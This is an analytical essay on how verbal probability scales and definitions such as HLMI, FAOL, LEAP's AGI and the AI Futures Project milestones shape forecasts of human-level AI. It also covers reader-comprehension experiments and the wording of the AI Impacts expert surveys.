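The American bands touch, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a term. The British bands have gaps between them, and 50% falls in one, so British analysts have no official term for a 50% chance. The IPCC's bands overlap. Its "likely" covers everything over 66%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this is not intuitive, since a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

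The imaginary forecaster who gave AI a 60% chance of matching a typical person in most professions by the end of 2030 could call that "likely" under the American or British scale. She could not do so under the IPCC's scale, but she could use "more likely than not", an extra term for anything over 50%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's five-band scale, in which "likely" runs from 60% to 90%, so her 60% would be just high enough.

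The differences matter most around 40%. An American analyst who puts an event at 40% has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate would write "realistic possibility". In Kucharski's quiz, people took these phrases to mean 19% and 57% on average. The two analysts agree, but the public could easily think they disagree about whether the event will happen.

"Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's rule against adjectives. PHIA says that research informed its choice of terms and that they match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. That may be true of most of the yardstick, but it is hard to believe of this phrase, which had the widest spread of answers in the quiz. The American band for "unlikely" starts at 20%, but at least half of the people in the quiz put the word at 20% or lower. The American band for "likely", 55–80%, fits much better,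 covering most of the answers people give.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence reports often give the likelihood of an event and also rate the analyst's confidence as high, moderate or low. The confidence rating describes the basis for the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence that an obscure general has a 50% chance of attempting a coup. PHIA bases its ratings on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. PHIA says the rating can help to explain how susceptible a judgement is to change.

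A rating of this kind would be useful for forecasts of human-level AI. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved forward by more than a year in three months. Anyone planning around such a date would want to know how easily it might move again, and neither the date nor the probability shows this. The width of the forecaster's curve doesn't show it either, because a wide curve can be more stable than a narrow one.

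In practice, people mix up confidence and likelihood. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, described the problem in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024. In their example, which uses two imaginary countries, analysts can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this. The researchers call it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low. With weak evidence, the analysts should not have concluded that an invasion was almost certain.

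The example shows why the ratings are hard to keep apart. Poor sources lower confidence, but they should also move the likelihood away from the ends of the scale, so the two ratings are distinct but not independent. Everyday English adds to the confusion, because "I'm confident that it will rain" means that rain is very likely. A reader who sees "low confidence" beside a forecast could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the event probably won't happen.

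Official practice added to the confusion. In 1984 a US intelligence committee working on Soviet chemical weapons matched likelihood words with percentages but called the result a "Confidence Level Table". The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, included confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress responded by requiring agencies to express uncertainty or confidence properly, so the first version of Directive 203, in 2007, called for confidence levels. It did not define them, and agencies developed different criteria.

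Senior officials complained that they could not follow sentences containing both a confidence level and a likelihood, and since 2015 the directive has barred analysts from combining the two in one sentence. According to the university's researchers, the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and analysts seemed to give most reports a "moderate" confidence rating by default. The researchers offered four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

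### Whether readers follow a scale

A word scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in 2009 with sentences from IPCC reports, as Mandel and Irwin describe. Participants read sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" and estimated the lowest, highest and best-fitting probability the authors intended for each. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and some saw the official range printed beside the word, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Printing the range brought people's answers closer to the official meaning than the table did. It also narrowed their ranges and moved their estimates away from 50%. The team repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that the printed range worked better.

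Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on the American scale with 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one stating that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 230. One group saw the sentences without the official ranges. A second could click through to a table of the ranges, a third could see a word's range by moving the mouse over it, and the fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

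The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words, 39% with the table, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets.

This measure penalises narrow answers. Anyone who answered "60–70%" for the American "likely" would score only 40%, even though the whole answer lies within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin recalculated the results with a measure that doesn't penalise narrow answers. Scores rose for every format, but the advantage of the brackets remained.

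In their own experiment, Mandel and Irwin tested the NATO scale on 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Everyone first saw the scale and could look at it again. They then read an imaginary forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the chance that half of them would survive (or die) as a word, a word with its range, or a range alone. Half of the people who got only a word had seen a version of the scale without percentages.

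The simplest way to compare the experiments is by how often a person's single best estimate fell within the official range. The table includes a follow-up by Budescu's team on climate sentences, with figures taken from Wintle and colleagues. For the NATO scale, it leaves out people who saw the scale without percentages.

| Scale | Word alone | Word, with a table to consult | Word with the range beside it | Range alone |
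|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| US Directive 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| NATO | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because the scales have different bands and the experiments used different sentences. Within each row, the printed range clearly did better than the table. For the two scales with a word-alone group, the table did hardly better than the word alone.

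One reason is that people often don't look up the official ranges. In one of the climate experiments, participants opened the table about one time in eight. In Wintle's, 47% of those who could click through to it did so at least once, typically for only two of the eight sentences. But even among people who opened the table, the average overlap rose only to 44%. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people who were given only a word and went back to the scale just before answering still did worse than people who saw the numbers. Perhaps they forgot the official range within a minute, or their own sense of the word was stronger than the definition they had just read.

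Many of Mandel and Irwin's participants who saw only a word seemed unable to translate it into a number. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, and 37% of them answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw a word and a range and 6% of those who saw only a range. The forecast's mention of "half of these civilians" may have suggested the number to some of them, but the phrase alone can't have had much effect, because the people who saw ranges read it too and rarely answered 50%. About one person in ten gave 50% as the lowest, highest and best estimate, which Mandel and Irwin interpret as a sign that some people don't connect such words with numbers at all.

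The good results for printed ranges are not very surprising, since participants only had to copy a number in front of them. Yet nearly a fifth of the best estimates in Wintle's bracket group, and almost a third in Mandel and Irwin's, fell outside a range printed on the same screen. Some of these participants were probably giving their own opinion of how likely the event was instead of the analyst's.

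That may be a bigger problem for AI than for Afghanistan. In the follow-up on climate sentences, the average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", so people barely distinguished the two. Budescu's team also found that people's readings of the words correlated with their ideology and beliefs about climate change, whereas Wintle and colleagues found no link between their participants' politics and their best estimates. Many readers already have strong opinions about human-level AI, as they do about climate change, so the climate results may be the better guide, though nobody has tested this with AI forecasts.

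Newspaper readers get less help than any of these participants except those who saw only words. The headline has room for "likely" but not for the British or American table, which stays in the original document.

### Objections from analysts

PHIA uses words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst objects that even the words are too precise. The analyst writes that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the framework in Directive 203. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting it, and much of their best work went out in emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale is awkward. The analyst also recalls debates over whether to call an event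 "likely" or "very likely" that made no difference to the customer, and proposes four bands instead of seven.

Analysts have long tended to leave out the likelihood. Kesselman's *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008) examined 50 words in the main conclusions of US intelligence estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses. No scale of probability words has an entry for "will", so readers have to decide whether it means certainty or only a strong opinion.

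A published scale could even do harm if analysts use its words loosely. A reader who knows Directive 203 will read "likely" as 55–80%, while the analyst may only have meant "I think so".

The complaint that the scale is too fine is weaker. The former analyst describes the directive as asking for judgements in steps of 5 percentage points, but only the two end bands are that narrow. "Likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points. Some people can also make finer distinctions than the scale asks for. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of world events can reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, although people usually come up with only five or six words when asked for terms that express probability. Whether finer numbers make forecasts more accurate is a separate question. A four-band scale would be easier to remember but would hide differences that analysts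 can see.

As for false precision, the same paper describes a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011. The unit's director, Barnes, had analysts put a number out of ten after each verbal likelihood, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first, especially to percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that the practice drew more attention to the judgements. He was assessing his own reform, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But a range such as 60–90% doesn't look calculated, and in Mandel and Irwin's experiment it communicated the analyst's meaning as well without a word attached as with one.

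The choice of words over numbers may reflect writers' preferences more than readers'. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. They also mention the psychologist Beyth-Marom's suggestion that some forecasters like words because verbal forecasts are harder to prove wrong.

### Scales applied to AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used the yardstick to forecast the effects of AI. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, prints the scale near the top and uses its words throughout. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of hacking operations more effective. It also judged that there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did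 not change. That forecast gives no probability for the case in which defences improve.

One of the judgements resembles a forecast of human-level AI because it is about when machines will be able to do a skilled job without people. The NCSC considered the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 25–35%. The likelihood is as clear as a word can make it, but several things about the event are unclear.

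"Development" could mean that somebody builds such a system in a laboratory or that criminals use one against a real target. "Fully automated" could rule out any human involvement or allow a person to choose the victim and press a button. The document's glossary defines artificial intelligence, frontier AI and vulnerability, but not "fully automated" or "advanced". "To 2027" has the same problem as "by 2030". An analyst might reasonably put the loosest version of this event at 60% and the strictest at 5%. The NCSC's analysts could have approved the sentence while thinking of different events, much as the members of Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" but meant different odds by it.

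In the next sentence, the NCSC writes that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no likelihood attached. Taken literally, this rules out something the previous sentence gave a roughly three in ten chance. The NCSC also writes that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55–75%, but it is hard to see how anyone could decide afterwards whether a development had been surprising enough to count.

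American officials have made a similar forecast in looser form. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the agencies' yearly threat review to the Senate in March 2026. In her prepared remarks, included in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she forecast that AI innovation "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", but she gave no scale for "likely". If she was using the word as Directive 203 defines it, she meant 55–80%, but a speech may not follow the rules for written analysis. Even a percentage would not help much, because she did not explain what would count as acceleration or by when it would happen.

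Gabbard gave an example from August 2025, when attackers used an AI tool to extort data from government, healthcare, emergency and religious organisations. She did not say how much of the work the tool did. Someone scoring the NCSC's forecast would need to know that, and how much human involvement the NCSC meant to allow.

Directive 203 instructs analysts to reduce ambiguity about the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome". It provides a table of seven ranges for likelihood, but only an instruction to be clear about the nature of the outcome. This is understandable, because events can't be placed on a single scale as probabilities can.

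## What "surpass human intelligence" can mean

To define an event such as "surpass human intelligence", a forecaster has to make several choices. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), starts with three: which tasks, which types of intelligence and which humans. The forecaster also has to decide how much the system may cost, whether it must be in use or merely possible, whether one system has to do all the work, and whether it has to succeed every time.

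### Seven event definitions

People who run surveys or build forecasting models write down at least some of these choices. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same name, shortened to HLMI, for a much harder milestone that covers every task instead of most professions. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

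The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave of questions, which includes a definition of AGI that gives percentages for almost every part.

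The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder (AC). The next is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After that comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The footnotes to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) give the resource limits for all three.

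| Event | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | In use? | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's event | Most professions | Typical person | None | No | One |
| HLMI | Every task, unless being human is itself an advantage | "Human workers" | Cheaper than the workers | No | Any number of machines |
| FAOL | Every occupation, with the same exception | "Human workers" | Cheaper than the workers | No | Any number of machines |
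| LEAP's AGI | 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th percentile professional in 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | Must be on sale | One |
| AC | All coding at a company building AGI | The company's coders without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | No | Many copies |
| SAR | All AI research at such a company, including the coding | The best human researchers without AI | 1% of computing power for research decisions, 5% for coding | No | Many copies |
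| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested as 95% of US remote jobs | Top human experts | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs | No | Many copies |

None of the seven definitions includes a success rate.

### Which tasks

"Every task" includes physical ones. In the same questionnaire, AI Impacts asked when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. Folding laundry is part of a job, so HLMI and FAOL both depend on it, unlike LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures milestones. A forecaster who expects software to master office work long before robots master laundry should date HLMI well after LEAP's AGI.

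It also matters whether the exceptions are tasks or jobs. Suppose an AI can do 90% of the tasks in every office job but fails at the rest. It meets LEAP's condition on tasks, although it can't fully replace any office worker. Another AI might do 95% of remote jobs from start to finish but none of the work in the other 5%. It meets the TED-AI test, but it fails LEAP's condition if those other jobs include even one whole occupation. A newspaper could describe either AI as able to do 90% of office work.

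The word "virtually" is also ambiguous. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that a definition based on "virtually all cognitive tasks" is useless until someone says how many that is. The reader compared it to forecasting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% takes far more energy than reaching 98%. The complaint is a little unfair, because the project's footnote does give a figure, 95% of remote jobs. But few readers check footnotes, and the shorter descriptions vary. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing.

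### Which people

HLMI sets the bar at "human workers", which could mean average workers or the best ones. AI Impacts told respondents that the machines must be unaided but did not say whether the workers could use AI. By 2026, access to AI makes a big difference to how hard the workers are to beat.

LEAP's organisers were more careful, but their post contains two standards. In the main text, AGI has to outperform the 90th percentile professional. A footnote instead defines it as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession of 1,000 people, a system could meet the main text's standard while about 100 people still did the job better. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit. It may be only a careless summary, since the main text has all the detail, but someone who quotes the forecast from the footnote will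 attach the panel's dates to a harder standard.

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no machine could ever surpass them. LEAP's reference to 2025 performance addresses a milder version of this difficulty, since people get better at their jobs as their tools improve.

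The AI Futures Project tries to define superhuman ability with a formula. Its milestone after SAR is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one:

AI's score − best human's score = 2 × (best human's score − median human's score)

The scores are in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9 above it. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would score that high. The formula is exact, but nobody could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with people, and there is no reason to trust the bell curve that far out.

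### Cost, availability and the number of machines

Some definitions limit how much the AI may cost, and the choice of limit can shift a forecast by months or years. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a system that costs five times as much as a human worker, LEAP's limit, would match the worker's cost in about 14 months. Müller and Bostrom set no limit, so even a system that costs 1,000 times as much as a worker would meet their definition, and it would take about five years to match the worker's cost. More capable systems may also need far more computing power, which would lengthen both periods.

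Forecasts also differ in whether they concern what AI can do or what people do with it. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but feasibility has several meanings even within that questionnaire. For single tasks such as folding laundry, it means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. For FAOL, it is enough that machines "could be built", with no time limit. LEAP requires a product that people can buy, so a system that a company keeps to itself doesn't count, however capable it is. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists events other than capability milestones that people date when they discuss AI timelines, including the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

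The AC and SAR milestones depend on whether a company would rather lose its human staff or its AI, a test that is easy to misread. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 100 units of software, the AI alone 120, and both together 300. The company would rather lose the engineers, so the AC has arrived. But firing them would cut its output by 60%, so they are far from obsolete. The AI Futures Project's summary, that an AC replaces the entire coding staff, is stronger than its test supports.

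HLMI and FAOL allow any number of machines, so a thousand specialised programs and robots could together satisfy them. LEAP requires a single system. Musser explains why this matters by separating generality from level of intelligence. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good. A collection of narrow machines could therefore do all human work even if most people wouldn't call any of them intelligent.

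### Which event has to come first

If the conditions for one of these events include all the conditions for another, the harder event can't happen first. It also can't be more likely than the easier event to happen by any given date.

| If this has happened | This has happened too | As long as |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | AC | No further condition, because a SAR must by definition also be an AC |
| HLMI | FAOL | Machines that can do every task in an occupation can do the occupation |
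| FAOL | Müller and Bostrom's event | Someone has built the machines, and a group of machines counts as one |
| TED-AI | SAR | AI research isn't one of the excepted tasks, and the AI can do it within SAR's limits on computing power |
| HLMI | LEAP's AGI | "Human workers" includes the 90th percentile, and one system does all the work and is on sale |

Only the first row holds without any assumptions. The condition in the second row is weak, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the researchers in the 2023 survey gave median years of 2116 for FAOL and 2047 for HLMI. To be consistent, the imaginary forecaster who gives HLMI a 24% chance by the end of 2030 must give FAOL at least a 24% chance by then.

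Either LEAP's AGI or Müller and Bostrom's event could come first. An AI could reach the 90th percentile in every office job while most physical professions remained out of reach, or match a typical person in most professions without getting near the 90th percentile in any. LEAP's panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year when this would happen. They could agree years after a system meets the definition, or before any system does.

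Forecasters often put these milestones in an order that doesn't follow from the definitions. Mowshowitz writes that a SAR would quickly lead to a TED-AI or to superintelligence, because the company could use it to build better AI. That forecast may well be right, but in the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until there is much more computing power.

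### True and false in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

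If "surpass human intelligence" means that AI can help to do something no person had managed alone, it became true by that date at the latest. If it means that unaided machines can do what the best mathematicians do, the proof doesn't settle whether it is true. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams' headline credited "an Anthropic mathematician", while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI. Someone who saw only the first headline would have a quite different idea of whether the machine worked unaided from someone who saw only the second.

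Results are different on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of one question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

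The researchers' main measure is the chance that a model gets a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is:

(ways to pick 4 from the *c* correct tries) ÷ (ways to pick 4 from all 6 tries)

Six correct answers to a question score 1, but five score only 5 ÷ 15, or a third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer in 24 cuts it by two thirds. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

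The experiment doesn't show that the models are still less reliable than people. Four people answered the original question in each family, and they were right 90.8% of the time. The top models therefore did better than the average person on a single try, even though the researchers had favored people by keeping only questions that at least three of the four people got right and some earlier model got wrong. Nobody asked the people to answer 16 times. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 21%. Real people are surely more consistent than that, since someone who has counted the mugs once can usually count them again, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

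The results do show that people did worst on logic and mathematics and best on questions about images, while the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. A forecaster who thinks of intelligence as logic could reasonably say that AI has surpassed human intelligence, while one who includes visual perception could reasonably disagree.

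HLMI clearly had not arrived. It covers every task, including AI research, and in November even Lifland and colleagues, who are among the more bullish forecasters, did not expect SAR until 2027.

### Whether the looseness matters

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology. In their view, the definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no pithy definition. Hanna and Bender are mainly concerned that promises of AGI attract public money and discourage regulation. But if they are right that the term has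 no precise meaning, a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't predict any particular event.

The critics are right about the word "AGI". The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned it for the same reason, and uses it only for the whole bundle of its milestones. The criticism also applies to "surpass human intelligence" in a headline, but not to AC or HLMI, which are precise enough for people to disagree about when they will arrive. HLMI also doesn't seem to suit any company's business, since it requires machines to do every task, a much higher bar than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work".

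The profit test is precise, but that isn't enough to make it a good measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a rather limited product or lose money on a brilliant system. Similarly, four researchers at the University of California San Diego say in a university article by Erika Johnson that economic demands on language models can distort judgements of whether AGI has arrived.

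Hanna and Bender's claim about technology has held up less well. In June 2025 they described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words. Seventeen months later, a model built on that principle helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The result doesn't make "AGI" any better defined, but it makes it harder to argue that the term refers to nothing close at hand.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is less worried about this vagueness. He thinks it hardly matters while AGI is far away and matters more as AGI gets closer, just as someone driving from London to Edinburgh can set off without knowing the street but will need it on reaching the suburbs. Ord makes much the same point with his comparison to a cloud around a mountain.

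The imaginary forecaster's median is early 2030 for Müller and Bostrom's event and the end of 2035 for HLMI, almost six years later. Choosing HLMI, the harder event, lengthens the wait by only a tenth when measured from 1972, from 58 years to 64, but nearly triples it when measured from December 2026, from about three years to nine.

Vague wording about the later milestones also matters less if AI moves quickly from one to the next. In the spring of 2026, Lifland wrote that the project's model put about one year between AC and ASI with Kokotajlo's settings, or 1.75 years with one of those settings changed to Lifland's own. If progress is that fast, all the AI Futures milestones fall close together, and it hardly matters which one a forecaster means. But in December 2025, Lifland gave a 40% chance that getting from AC to ASI would take three years or more. People who disagree about the speed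 of progress will therefore also disagree about how much definitions matter.

Irving's comparison works well for vague terms but badly for ambiguous ones. Outdoing any single person and outdoing everyone put together may be as far apart as Edinburgh and Oslo, and a driver needs to know which city is the destination before setting off. Definitions of AGI can differ as much. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a group that evaluates AI models, quotes one from 1997 under which AGI would be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, which is very different from matching the median person on most cognitive tasks.

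The comparison also assumes that there is only one road. Genewein and colleagues make a similar assumption when they defend their own loose definitions. They treat intelligence as a continuum, based on a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all the tasks a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × performance on the task

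Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. They argue that the exact thresholds don't matter much if AGI and ASI are far apart on this scale. But nobody can calculate the score, and they acknowledge that real systems may be well ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. *Humanity's First Exam* and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) both found this unevenness. The latter gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57% but found critical weaknesses in long-term memory. When abilities are this uneven, two definitions that both sound like "about as clever as a person" can be met years apart.

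Forecasters can use the same carefully worded definition and still disagree widely, as the AC milestone shows. Lifland and Kokotajlo share a definition and work on the same model. They measure how capable an AI is by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo thought an AC would need to manage tasks of one year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Lifland attributed this mostly to different views of how reliable an AC has to be and how to count the time when many people work on a task in parallel. That single difference moved the model's date by 14 months. There is still a practical reason to write better definitions as the date gets closer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that the choice of terms can affect how well laws work.

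A reader of the project's blog also objected that no company faces the choice in the AC definition, so imagining the outcome would not settle a dispute about whether the milestone had passed. One of the project's authors conceded the weaknesses, but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse and asked whether the reader had a better one. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. Anyone with access to the accounts could check that, but the result would depend on the price of AI as well as on how good it is.

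## How question wording changes the dates experts give

Even when the event is carefully defined, the date a group of experts gives depends on how the question is worded. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts first ran in 2016. AI Impacts writes several versions of its main questions, assigns them to respondents at random and compares the answers.

### How the survey works

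*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, 15% of those it reached. The invitation offered $50 and was vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions. Software then picked each person's questions at random. One group gave dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and a smaller group gave dates for FAOL, which covers every occupation.

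Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities format and gave the number of years until the event was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. The other half got the fixed-years format and gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the first round, which AI Impacts kept so that later rounds would be comparable.

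The researchers then chose the gamma curve that came closest to each person's three answers. Gamma curves rise smoothly from zero and level off at 100%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format were 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 that reaches 50% at 20 years gives 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50 years, so it would closely fit a person who gave those answers.

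Finally, the researchers averaged the curves:

group's probability by a given year = sum of everyone's probabilities by that year ÷ number of people

The published median year is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It may not match any one researcher's median year, or the median of those years.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, median year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
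| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, median year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the median years | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Answers for HLMI and FAOL | 259 and 97 | 461 and 202 | 1,714 and 774 |

These numbers are old for such a fast-moving subject. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them since. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave 2047 as the median from the latest large survey.

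### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, although the definitions imply it should come no later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts chose the groups at random from the same population, so their real opinions should be about the same. The gap appeared in all three rounds, which makes it very unlikely to come from chance differences between the groups.

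Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They suggest several explanations, and the published data allow rough checks on some of them.

Carelessness is the easiest explanation to reject for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. For at least one question, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, and others typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the form wanted a number of years. The researchers removed or corrected these answers, and any random mistakes they missed wouldn't make FAOL look later than HLMI three times in a row. The gap also appears before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

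The question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. Grace and colleagues, who had tested the questions on researchers and students, thought some respondents might have given a date for that world instead. Specialists have made this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the question asks only about feasibility.

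The HLMI question also told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the fixed-years format, researchers gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years, and FAOL 25% within 50 years. If a disruption would rule out FAOL completely, and FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI without one, then the assumption could explain the whole gap only if the chance of avoiding disruption were at most 25 ÷ 55, or about 45%. Researchers would have to see at least a 55% chance of a disaster for science, and few people do.

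The questions asked before FAOL are a better candidate explanation. Respondents first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by scientific jobs with 77. Only then did respondents date the automation of all jobs, having just thought of a very hard case. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may not have thought of any particular task.

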